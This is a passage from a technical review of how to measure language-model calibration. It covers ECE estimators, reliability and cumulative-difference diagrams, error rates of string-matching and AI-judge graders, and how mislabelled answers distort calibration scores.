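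Suppose a model is right on 75% of its answers at confidence 0.9, and the fitted function lowers 0.9 to 0.8. Each correct answer contributes −0.1 and each wrong one contributes 0.9, so the average is 0.75 × (−0.1) + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.15, which is the true gap. The average would be the same if the function had returned 0.75, but it would be −0.15 if the function had returned 0.95.

A wrong direction can only lower the expected score, so V-ECE underestimates ECE on average, although the evaluator raises it slightly by replacing negative totals with zero. Mistakes are most likely where the gap is small, and there they lower the score only slightly. Binned ECE tends to overestimate ECE because it uses the same labels to fit the bin shares and measure the gaps. Averaging the contributions of overconfident and underconfident answers separately also shows how much of the ECE comes from each.

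Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 classifiers that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data. To know the true error, they fitted a flexible model to each classifier's record, treated the fitted curve as the truth, and drew new labels from it. Most of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012. The results for absolute error include:

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true ECE | Estimates above the true ECE | Total error, relative to total true ECE |
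|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| Isotonic curve | 1.40 | 93% | 34% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% | 37% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to smooth ECE, whose guarantee is about the distance from calibration, not ECE. A simpler version of V-ECE, which recalibrates with a three-parameter curve instead of an ensemble of decision trees, did slightly better than the default. It takes about 3 milliseconds per 1,000 answers, compared with 1.6 seconds for the default.

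V-ECE has no clear advantage for squared error. V-ECE and the correction that Kumar and colleagues use both had a total error of 25%, but the median estimate was 0.48 times the true value for V-ECE and 0.97 times for the correction. Berta and colleagues write that V-ECE was significantly more accurate, but their detailed results show no significant difference.

V-ECE was also worse than 15 equal-width bins at ranking models by ECE. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between estimated and true ECE averaged 0.66 for V-ECE and 0.79 for the bins. An overestimate that all the models share doesn't change their order. Binned ECE may therefore be good enough for comparing models on the same questions, while V-ECE is better for judging how large the error is. Neither finding comes from language models, whose errors may be larger and follow other patterns.

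### Binned diagrams with counts and error bars

A score can't show where a model is overconfident, so evaluators also need a diagram. A binned reliability diagram should show how many answers each bin holds, because a large gap in a nearly empty bin contributes little to the ECE and may be due to chance.

A rough 95% error bar extends two standard errors, 2√(acc(1 − acc)/n), on each side of the share of correct answers, acc. For the bin with 36 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 0.59 to 0.85. This range includes the mean confidence of 0.80, so the bin alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten such bars misses the diagonal.

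In many diagrams, bins are flat bars, which can mislead. Kängsepp and colleagues give the example of a bar that covers confidences from 0 to 0.1 and has a height of 0.08. It looks close to the diagonal, but the mean confidence in the bin is 0.02, so the gap is 0.06. They suggest sloping the top of each bar at 45 degrees so that the distance from the top to the diagonal equals the gap throughout the bin. They also choose the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the bars to part of the data and checking how well they predict the remaining labels.

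### Isotonic diagrams and uncertainty bands

Isotonic regression fits the labels as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as confidence rises. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) use it in their CORP reliability diagrams. The fitting procedure starts with the share of correct answers at each confidence and merges neighboring groups wherever the share falls. The data determine the groups, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose the number of bins.

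In the earlier example with ten answers, the shares of correct answers were 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.75 at confidences of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The fall from 1.0 to 0.75 breaks the rule, so the procedure merges the last two groups, which together have five correct answers out of six. The curve is then 0, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.83, and the average gap drops from 0.18 to 0.11. Merging removes noise if the fall is due to chance, but hides part of the miscalibration if the fall is real.

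Flat stretches in the curve show where the procedure merged groups. A long stretch means that accuracy didn't rise with confidence in that range, or that the range held too few answers to show a rise.

Kängsepp and colleagues found that isotonic curves and two families of smooth curves were typically closer to the true curve than binned diagrams. But in tests by Berta and colleagues, the squared calibration error from CORP, a method that uses isotonic curves, was above the true value in 99% of cases, with a median ratio of 4.3. Like binned ECE, CORP measures the gaps on the same labels it used to fit the curve.

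One kind of uncertainty band surrounds the diagonal and helps readers judge whether a curve's departure from it could be due to chance. The evaluator assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated, draws a random label for each answer using the model's confidence as the probability of a 1, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the band covers the middle 95% of the refitted curves at each confidence. If the real curve leaves the band, chance is an unlikely explanation at that confidence, although a curve with many points may leave the band somewhere by chance.

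The other kind of band surrounds the fitted curve and shows how much the curve changes when the evaluator resamples the answers. These bands usually come from the bootstrap, so they may be too narrow. Sun and colleagues found this problem with bootstrap intervals around the squared error.

### Smoothed diagrams

A kernel-smoothed diagram replaces the bars with a continuous curve. The curve's height at each confidence level is a weighted average of the correctness labels, with more weight on answers whose confidence is close to that level. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the same bell-curve width as for smooth ECE and vary the line's thickness to show how many answers lie near each point. In one of their examples, the ECE was 0.161 with 15 bins, and the smooth ECE was 0.138.

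Readers should ignore the curve where the line is thin. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, but the smoothed curve is a horizontal line that meets the diagonal only at 0.5. Only the part near 0.5 reflects actual answers. The smoothing width equals the reported score, so the diagram also blurs more detail when miscalibration is large.

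Smoothed reliability diagrams, like ordinary ones, don't directly show how well confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports that this made it hard to compare two recalibration methods using smoothed diagrams. The paper's diagrams plot this separation alongside calibration.

### Plots of cumulative differences

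Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, recommend a plot that needs neither bins nor smoothing. The evaluator sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence and keeps a running total of y − c, divided by the number of answers N. After k answers, the total is

D(k) = (1/N) × Σ (y − c)

summed over the first k answers. The plot shows D(k) against k/N.

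The slope of the line shows calibration, and its height at any one point doesn't matter. A flat stretch means the model is well calibrated in that range, a downward slope means it is overconfident, and an upward slope means it is underconfident. The average slope between two points equals accuracy minus average confidence for the answers between them.

For the ten answers in the earlier example, the plot starts at 0 and reaches −0.06 after the two answers at 0.3, −0.08 after those at 0.6, −0.04 after those at 0.8, and −0.10 after those at 0.9. The slopes of these four segments, −0.30, −0.10, +0.20 and −0.15, equal the gaps at the four confidence values. The final height, −0.10, is the model's accuracy minus its mean confidence.

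The cumulative plot can also show gaps that cancel within a bin. In the earlier example with half of the answers at 0.82 and half at 0.88, a single bin shows no gap, but the plot rises to 0.05 and falls back to zero.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues summarize the plot by its range, the highest point minus the lowest. This equals the largest total gap over any run of consecutive sorted answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, chance alone produces an average range of about 1.6 × √(Σ c(1 − c))/N in a large sample, or about 0.02 for 1,000 answers with confidence near 0.8. As the sample grows, the range shrinks toward zero if the model is calibrated and stays above zero if it isn't.

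But the range doesn't estimate ECE. In the example with 0.82 and 0.88, the range is 0.05 and the ECE is 0.10. If the direction of the gap changed many times, the range could be tiny even when the ECE was large. The range also depends on the order of tied answers. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues order them at random, which can change the range from 0.10 to 0.13 in the ten-answer example. For verbalized confidence, it is safer to plot a point only after the last answer at each confidence value.

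They tested the plot on a classifier's predictions for all 1,281,167 training images in ImageNet. The plot showed that the model was well calibrated for the images with confidence of at least 0.97, a third of the total. This was not easy to see in the binned diagrams. For single classes of 1,300 images, binned errors varied widely with the number of bins. Their binned error weights each bin by its width instead of by its number of answers, so the usual binned ECE may vary less.

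### What a departure from the diagonal means

If a departure from the diagonal is too large to be due to chance, the average correctness label at that confidence differs from the confidence. The diagram doesn't show which answers have the wrong confidence or why. A point below the diagonal at 0.9 could mean that the model is overconfident on every topic, or that it is well calibrated on history and badly overconfident on mathematics. A curve on the diagonal could also hide overconfidence on one topic and underconfidence on another.

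All the estimators and diagrams described here also assume that the labels are correct. They estimate how often answers at a given confidence are labeled correct, which is the true share of correct answers only if the labels are right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives many answers a confidence of 0.80, and a string-matching rule accepts no wrong answers but rejects 10% of the correct ones. The share labeled correct is then 0.72 on average. With 50 answers, the error bar is wide enough to include 0.80, but with 50,000 it runs from about 0.716 to 0.724, so the model would clearly appear overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

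## How often do graders mislabel free-form answers?

In tests against careful human labels, string-matching rules often reject far more than 10% of correct answers. AI judges make fewer errors but can still reject 15% to 20% of correct answers.

The **false acceptance rate**, a, is the share of wrong answers that a grader marks correct. The **false rejection rate**, 1 − b, is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong, so b is the share of correct answers it accepts. Researchers estimate both rates by comparing the grader's labels with gold labels, which are careful human labels treated as the truth.

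Few researchers check their graders against human judgments. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers that evaluate confidence methods for generated text. AI judges were the most common graders (26 papers), followed by word-overlap scores (19) and exact or approximate string matching (14). Only six papers used human labels, and seven didn't make clear how they graded answers. Of the 61 papers without human labels, 14 compared their grader with human judgments.

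### How each grader decides

Suppose again that "George Eliot" is the only reference answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" One model correctly answers "Mary Ann Evans". Another wrongly answers "Charles Dickens, not George Eliot", which contains the reference answer.

**Exact match** accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after a program converts both to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles. It rejects both answers, including the correct one, "Mary Ann Evans". It would also reject "George Eliot wrote it".

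**Containment** accepts any answer that includes a reference answer. It accepts "George Eliot wrote it" but misgrades both test answers, rejecting Mary Ann Evans and accepting Dickens. Some papers call this rule exact match, including *ECUASₙ* (2026), a paper on how to score systems that report their uncertainty.

**Token F1** measures how many words the answer and the reference share. If the answer has n words, the reference has m, and they share k, then

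F1 = 2k/(n + m)

"Mary Ann Evans" shares no words with "George Eliot" and scores 0. The Dickens answer shares two of its five words with "George Eliot", so it scores 4/7, or 0.57.

**ROUGE-L**, which comes from summarization research, counts only shared words that appear in the same order in both texts. Its scores for the two answers are also 0 and 0.57. Researchers label an answer correct if its score passes a cut-off, and the papers that Ilia and Aziz reviewed used cut-offs including 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The Dickens answer would be labelled correct at 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7.

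ROUGE-L also penalizes long answers. If an n-word answer contains the whole m-word reference, its score is 2m/(n + m), which falls below 0.3 once the answer is about six times as long as the reference. With a one-word reference and a cut-off of 0.3, ROUGE-L marks every answer of six or more words as wrong. Ilia and Aziz compared graders with human labels on 100 TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. ROUGE-L was among the better graders with a cut-off of 0.1 but near the middle with 0.3, and exact match was among the worst.

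**Trained answer-equivalence models**, such as BEM and PEDANTS, learn from examples of matching and non-matching answers to score how likely an answer is to mean the same as the reference. Such a model may accept Mary Ann Evans if its training linked her to George Eliot, but the shared words may also lead it to accept the Dickens answer.

An **AI judge** is a general language model with grading instructions. In the simplest setup, it receives the question, the reference answers and the answer it must grade. It should reject the Dickens answer because of the word "not". Its label for Mary Ann Evans depends on whether the model has learned the pen name and whether its instructions allow outside knowledge. If the instructions limit it to the reference list, it may reject the answer or decline to grade it.

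A judge with **retrieved evidence** also receives passages or notes about the question. If these include the fact that George Eliot was Mary Ann Evans's pen name, the judge can accept one name in place of the other and still reject Dickens, but its label is only as reliable as the evidence.

### Error rates on the same answers

In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared eight existing graders with their own, FactForm, on 998 answers from EVOUNA. EVOUNA contains answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing, to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and labels each answer by whether it agrees with the references. Half of the sampled answers were labeled correct and half incorrect.

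Feng and colleagues ran every grader before anyone labeled the answers. Two annotators then labeled 400 of them, looking up the facts without seeing the references or the scores. A third annotator settled their 44 disagreements. The 400 included all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one AI judge, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest, so the results are weighted to represent the full sample. In the final labels, 272 answers were correct, 112 were incorrect, and 16 were refusals or impossible to decide.

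| Grader | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 |
| AI judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| AI judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| AI judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Exact match and containment give only 0 or 1, so their figures are error rates. For graders that give scores in between, the figures are the average score for wrong answers and the average shortfall from 1 for correct ones. BEM's 0.395, for example, is its average score for wrong answers, not the share of them it accepts. The binary AI judge's figures are also averages, because Feng and colleagues averaged two runs and an answer accepted in only one of them scores 0.5.

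Exact match almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected about four in five correct ones. It rejects full sentences such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus" even when the reference list is right. In a pilot, the same researchers told the models to answer concisely, and exact match still rejected 42% of correct answers, enough to reverse a choice between confidence methods. In the main test, containment rejected far fewer correct answers than exact match, while the two trained models were mostly too lenient. The binary judge accepted few wrong answers but rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

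These false rejection rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary test, because EVOUNA marks half of the answers in the sample incorrect. About 30% of those were factually correct, and these wrongly rejected answers make up about 22% of all the correct answers in the sample. If EVOUNA had marked only 20% of the answers incorrect, that share would be about 7%.

Averaging the two error columns gives a balanced error of 0.112 for the binary judge and 0.077 for FactForm. The gold labels are also uncertain. If every disputed label followed the stricter annotator, the balanced errors would be 0.126 and 0.101, which would narrow FactForm's lead from 0.035 to 0.025.

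### Gaps in the reference list

A judge given only the references cannot reliably recognize a correct answer missing from the list. The list for the Ohio question has only Cleveland, formerly the state's largest city, and the binary judge scored Columbus 0. It also rejected "Melbourne" as the home of the comic character Dame Edna Everage, because the reference was the suburb of Moonee Ponds.

While developing FactForm, Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that EVOUNA marked incorrect but their annotators judged correct. These answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from judges with only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges with retrieved facts. Across all 624 development answers, binary judging against the references produced 5 false acceptances and 66 false rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete.

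Judge models sometimes grade by what they learned in training, even when it conflicts with the reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 judge models would grade by the new ones. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the same as guessing. The judges' most common error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. Plausible replacements caused smaller drops. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, even with random replacements. When a reference is out of date, the label may therefore depend on whether the judge model follows the reference or its training.

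FactForm addresses gaps in the references by looking up facts:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches based on the question alone, and a second call condenses the results into a short note. The answer plays no part in this step, so it can't influence which evidence the search finds.
2. The judge receives the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a fixed form. The form covers whether the answer commits to one candidate, whether it matches a reference, whether the note supports it, and whether it contains a false statement about the thing asked.
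3. A program converts the form into a score. A reference match gets 1. Without a match, the answer gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the answer gets partial credit for a near match, or otherwise a score based on the judge model's own knowledge. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.

The final score is 90% this result and 10% the judge's own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

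FactForm's false rejection figure was about half that of the AI judges, although it accepted wrong answers more often than the binary judge. Its balanced error was 0.035 lower than the binary judge's (95% interval 0.019 to 0.050). This advantage came from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the binary judge had the lower balanced error (0.192 versus 0.244). If a reference list is complete and current, a plain judge may be just as good, and it costs about a quarter as much.

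FactForm's advantage also depends on the judge model, which is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main results. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the other judges' was about 0.05 on the 285 labeled answers that all four AI graders scored, though this difference could be due to chance. Retrieved evidence can also cause new errors. One note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, so FactForm accepted "9" for a question whose correct answer was 8.

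### How ROUGE labels flattered hallucination detectors

Hallucination detectors flag answers that are likely to be wrong, often by measuring a model's uncertainty. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues examined how much the detectors' reported performance depends on the grader. Three annotators labeled 200 answers that Mistral-7B gave to Natural Questions. The researchers compared these labels with those from ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and from a GPT-4o mini judge that saw the reference answer.

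Both graders caught 95.7% of the wrong answers (recall). When they rejected an answer, ROUGE was right 40.1% of the time and the judge 73.6% (precision). These figures fit a sample of 70 wrong answers and 130 correct ones, in which each grader caught 67 of the wrong ones. ROUGE would then have rejected 100 correct answers and the judge 24, for false rejection rates of 77% and 18%. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so neither rate applies to an ordinary test.

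The same paper also compared ROUGE with the AI judge on all of two models' answers to three sets of questions. Against the judge's labels, ROUGE had a precision of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 for Mistral-7B, with recall of 0.93 and 0.97. When the prompt included five sample questions with short answers, precision rose to 0.87 and 0.74, probably because the models' answers then looked more like the references. On Natural Questions without these samples, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge.

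Most of ROUGE's errors were rejections of correct but wordy answers. For example, a 12-word sentence that correctly dates *Pride and Prejudice* to 1813 scores only 0.15 against the reference "1813". Wrong answers can also be accepted because they share words with the reference, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes", well above the cut-off.

The detectors looked much better with ROUGE labels than with the judge's. On Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered the AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% drop, though Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9% because they divide by the lower score. Eigenscore, which compares a model's internal activations across several answers, fell from 0.873 to 0.669, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning,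 fell from 0.836 to 0.729. For Llama, the changes were smaller on average, and some detectors scored higher with the judge's labels.

Answer length explains much of the drop. On the same Mistral answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.934 against ROUGE labels and 0.634 against the judge's labels. Because ROUGE marks long answers wrong, any detector that tracks length predicts ROUGE's labels well, even if it can't detect wrong answers.

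### What agreement with people leaves out

Recent papers often report the rate at which an AI judge agrees with people. GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with people 90% to 93% of the time in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts. An AI judge agreed with people on 92.7% of 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, and on 92.8% of 3,313 items from list-form answers in *ListQA* (2026). A majority vote of five models did no better, agreeing with people on 184 of 200 answers (92%) in *SciEGQA* (2025), a test on scientific documents.

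Agreement combines the two kinds of error. If a share π of the answers is correct, then

share of disagreements = π(1 − b) + (1 − π)a

Suppose that 70% of the answers are correct and a judge agrees with people on 92% of all the answers. If all its errors are false rejections, it rejects 11% of the correct answers, and if they are all false acceptances, it accepts 27% of the wrong ones.

A full table of agreements and disagreements shows which errors a judge makes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with people on 88.3%. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3% of those that people rejected, a pattern close to that of the binary judge on EVOUNA. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges of mathematics and reasoning answers, the best three judges mostly made the opposite error, with false acceptances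 making up 60% to 65% of their errors.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the labels are factually correct. In *AMA-Bench* and *Beyond Case Law*, the annotators and the judge both saw the reference answers, so an error in a reference could mislead both. The annotators in the EVOUNA comparison looked up the facts themselves, so that comparison is a harder test.

### Variation between runs

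An AI judge can give the same answer different labels in different runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. On the EVOUNA answers, the binary judge's scores from two runs differed by 0.018 on average. Each score is 0 or 1, so the label changed for about 1.8% of answers.

Judges can vary much more when they have to choose between two open-ended replies. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an identical test changed 21.2% of individual outcomes but moved the overall score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, likewise found little variation in average scores when GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. A stable average can therefore hide many changed labels, which matters because calibration scores depend on the label each answer gets.

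Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick its most probable next token, but some variation remains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) attributes this to how providers run their models. Requests from different users share the same hardware, and how the system groups them can slightly change the rounding in its calculations or which parts of the model process a request.

Averaging a judge's grades over R independent runs divides the random part of the error by √R but does not reduce errors the judge makes consistently. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade each student answer five times against a rubric. All five grades were the same in 89.5% of cases, but average accuracy was about 69% to 78%, depending on the dataset and model size.

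Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three AI judges repeated 73 of 84 errors that a specialized grading model had made with high confidence. Changing the judge model can also change more labels than running the same judge again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its own verdict about 86% of the time, while different judges agreed about 76% of the time.

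### Answers without a label

Some judges can decline to grade an answer, and others occasionally return output that a program can't read. DeepSeek-based AI judges left about 0.5% of the EVOUNA answers unscored. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Terra declined to score 8% to 13% of them. It declined only 0.1% when using FactForm, which gives a score even when the judge is unsure.

Leaving out the answers a grader marks "cannot judge" can distort the results, because it removes mostly correct answers from the test. When Feng and colleagues checked four earlier graders, 79% to 89% of these answers were correct, counting only those that humans had labeled correct or incorrect.

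Skipping answers can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. The Terra judges had balanced errors of 0.052 to 0.082 on the labeled answers they scored. On the full set, their balanced errors could be anywhere from 0.046 to 0.182, depending on whether they would have graded the skipped answers correctly.

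## What does a wrong label do to a calibration score?

A wrong label changes the measured accuracy, which is the share of answers the grader marks correct, but not the model's confidence. Grading errors therefore move points on a reliability diagram only vertically. How far the points move depends on how often the grader rejects correct answers, how often it accepts incorrect ones, and how often the model is right.

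### Measured accuracy is a straight-line function of true accuracy

Take all the answers at one confidence level, and let P be the share that are truly correct. The grader accepts a share b of the correct answers, which adds bP to the measured accuracy. It also accepts a share a of the wrong ones, which adds a(1 − P). Together,

measured accuracy = bP + a(1 − P) = a + (b − a)P

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, derive this relation for human annotators. They assume that a and b are the same at every confidence level. If a grader rejects a larger share of correct answers at some confidence levels than at others, no single straight line describes its effect.

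A perfect grader has a = 0 and b = 1. Any other grader that accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones has a slope, b − a, between 0 and 1. It maps true accuracies between 0 and 1 to measured accuracies between a and b, which flattens the reliability diagram. Even a model that is always right and always fully confident would get an ECE of 1 − b.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same relation to a model's overall accuracy. They point out that the measured and true values agree only at

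P = a/(a + 1 − b)

At one level of true accuracy, the wrong answers a grader accepts and the correct answers it rejects are equal in number, so measured accuracy is right. Below that level, the grader accepts more wrong answers than it rejects correct ones, so measured accuracy is too high. Above it, the reverse happens and measured accuracy is too low. For a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the level is 75%.

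*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a test on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, in which 20% of the labels used for recalibration were replaced at random with one of the other six. One classifier was right on 91% of the images. With b = 0.8 and a = 0.2/6, or about 0.033, the relation gives it a measured accuracy of about 0.73. Temperature scaling, a recalibration method that adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number, should then push its confidence about 0.18 too low. On correctly labeled test images, the classifier's ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.19, close to the predicted gap. Recalibrating with correct labels reduced it to 0.02.

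### More answers and more graders

Collecting more answers reduces chance error, but the measured accuracy then settles at a + (b − a)P instead of the true accuracy P, where a and b are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the grader accepts. A majority vote among several graders can reduce this distortion but generally doesn't remove it. Hanada and Futami prove that if the graders' errors don't depend on confidence, the vote acts like one grader with its own a and b. For example, if three graders each accept 5% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones, and err independently, their vote accepts 0.7% of wrong answers and 94% of correct ones. At a true accuracy of 0.9, the measured accuracy is about 0.85 with the vote, compared with 0.77 with one grader. The gain shrinks if the graders make the same mistakes.

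### A calibrated model that looks overconfident

Consider a perfectly calibrated model and a grader with a = 0.05 and b = 0.85. These rates are close to those that Feng and colleagues measured for AI judges. The measured accuracy is 0.05 + 0.80P:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | +0.03 |

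The model looks clearly overconfident at its highest confidence level and slightly underconfident at its lowest, and the error changes direction at a confidence of 0.25. If the answers are split equally among the three confidence levels, the ECE is 0.07 instead of zero, however many answers the evaluator collects.

Recalibrating the model on these labels would make its calibration worse. To reach a measured ECE of zero, it would have to give 0.77 confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. Underconfident models therefore get better calibration scores under a strict grader, and the effect is largest where models are most accurate.

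### An overconfident model that looks nearly calibrated

Now take a model that always states a confidence of 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time, so its true ECE is 0.20. A lenient grader accepts every correct answer and 40% of the wrong ones (a = 0.4 and b = 1). The measured accuracy is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76

and the ECE is 0.04. Lenient grading has hidden four-fifths of the overconfidence. With the stricter grader from the previous example, the same answers would have a measured accuracy of 0.53 and an ECE of 0.27.

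A false acceptance rate of 0.4 is plausible. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, BEM had a false acceptance figure of 0.395, but it also had a false rejection figure of 0.153. If both figures were error rates, the measured accuracy would be 0.67 and the ECE 0.13, because the false rejections would offset some of the false acceptances.

### How far wrong labels can move the score

In both examples, the error rates are known and don't vary with confidence. Even when neither is true, wrong labels change binned ECE by at most the share of labels that are wrong, provided the bins stay the same.

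To prove this, let y be the correct label of an answer, y′ the grader's label and c the confidence. For each bin, let S be the sum of y − c over its answers and S′ the sum of y′ − c. Binned ECE is the total of |S| over all bins, divided by the number of answers N. With the grader's labels, it is the total of |S′| divided by N.

The confidences cancel in S′ − S, leaving the sum of y′ − y. Each wrong label adds 1 or −1 to this sum, and each right label adds nothing. If the bin holds w wrong labels, the triangle inequality gives

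| |S′| − |S| | ≤ |S′ − S| ≤ w

Adding up the bins and dividing by N gives

|ECE with the grader's labels − ECE with correct labels| ≤ share of labels that are wrong

The proof applies to equal-width and equal-mass bins, which depend only on the confidences. It doesn't cover the monotonic sweep or isotonic regression, because changing a label can change how they group the answers.

The lenient grader in the second example reaches this limit. In that example, 40% of answers are wrong, and the grader mislabels 40% of those, or 16% of all answers, which lowers the ECE by 0.16. The strict grader in the first example mislabels 10% of all answers but raises the ECE by only 0.07, because false acceptances partly offset false rejections at each confidence level.

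If a typical AI judge agrees with people on 92% of answers and the people are right, the ECE could be off by up to 0.08. A reported ECE of 0.05 could then come from a true binned ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.13. When an evaluator compares two confidence methods on the same answers, their ECEs could be off in opposite directions, so the difference between them could be off by up to 0.16.

The Brier score has the same limit. A wrong label changes an answer's squared difference by |2c − 1|, where c is the confidence in that answer, so the change is at most 1. The change is close to 0 when the confidence is near 0.5 and close to 1 when the confidence is near 0 or 1.

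For RMS calibration error, the guarantee is weaker. The triangle inequality also applies to root-mean-square averages, so this error changes by at most

√( Σ (n/N) × e² )

where n is the number of answers in a bin, e is the share of them with wrong labels, and the sum runs over the bins. If every bin has the same share of wrong labels, the limit equals that share, as it does for ECE. But grading errors may be concentrated in a few bins. Since e² is never larger than e, the most that an evaluator can guarantee from the overall share of wrong labels is its square root. With 8% of labels wrong, that is 0.28.

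An extreme case shows why the square root is necessary. Suppose a model gives 1% of its answers a confidence of 1.0. These answers are all correct, but the grader marks them all wrong. If the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest and their labels are right, the ECE is 0.01 but the RMS calibration error is 0.10.

### Two audits of real labels

A handful of wrong labels can matter a lot when a model makes few mistakes. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put the same 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They graded the answers by string matching, then checked every answer marked wrong. After dropping one disputed question, they found that four of DeepSeek's 13 remaining answers marked wrong were correct, as were three of Sonnet's 11.

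Most of the corrected labels involved wording, such as "Hazell" in place of "James Hazell". In one case the answer key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. Measured accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet, partly because one question was dropped.

After the audit, DeepSeek's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.029. Four wrong labels among 99 could have raised it to as much as 0.069. Meyer and colleagues didn't check the answers that the rule had accepted, so any wrong answers among them are still labeled correct.

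*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that correcting two of 500 labels left the ECEs of three confidence methods unchanged to four decimal places, at 0.0363, 0.1905 and 0.2602. An AI judge had graded the answers, and the corrections came from a manual review of the 214 that didn't exactly match a reference or alias.

The limit allows a change of 0.004, but one correction turned a 0 into a 1 and the other turned a 1 into a 0. Such corrections offset each other exactly if the answers are in the same bin, or in bins where the model errs in the same direction. One method's Brier score did change slightly, from 0.0718 to 0.0715, because the effect of each correction on that score depends on the confidence of the corrected answer.

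### The same answers under two grading rules

Whether stricter grading raises or lowers a model's ECE depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much this can affect a comparison between verbalized and token confidence. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave a short answer and the probability that the answer was correct. They then kept the answers and stated probabilities fixed and changed other parts of the measurement.

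An answer's token confidence depended on the text placed before it. The bare context was just the question followed by "Answer:". The original context was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. For the same answers, average token confidence was 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 in the original one.

They also tried replacing their main grading rule, which accepted an answer if it matched a reference, contained one or was contained in one, with exact match. They left TruthfulQA out of this comparison because exact match accepted fewer than 5% of its answers. In the other 15 combinations, switching to exact match lowered average accuracy from 0.493 to 0.387.

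The switch changed the ECE gap, the difference between the ECEs of verbalized and token confidence, by an average of 0.181 in the bare context but only 0.005 in the original one. The reason is where each method's average confidence lies relative to accuracy. A simplified example, with one confidence value per method, shows the effect when measured accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.4:

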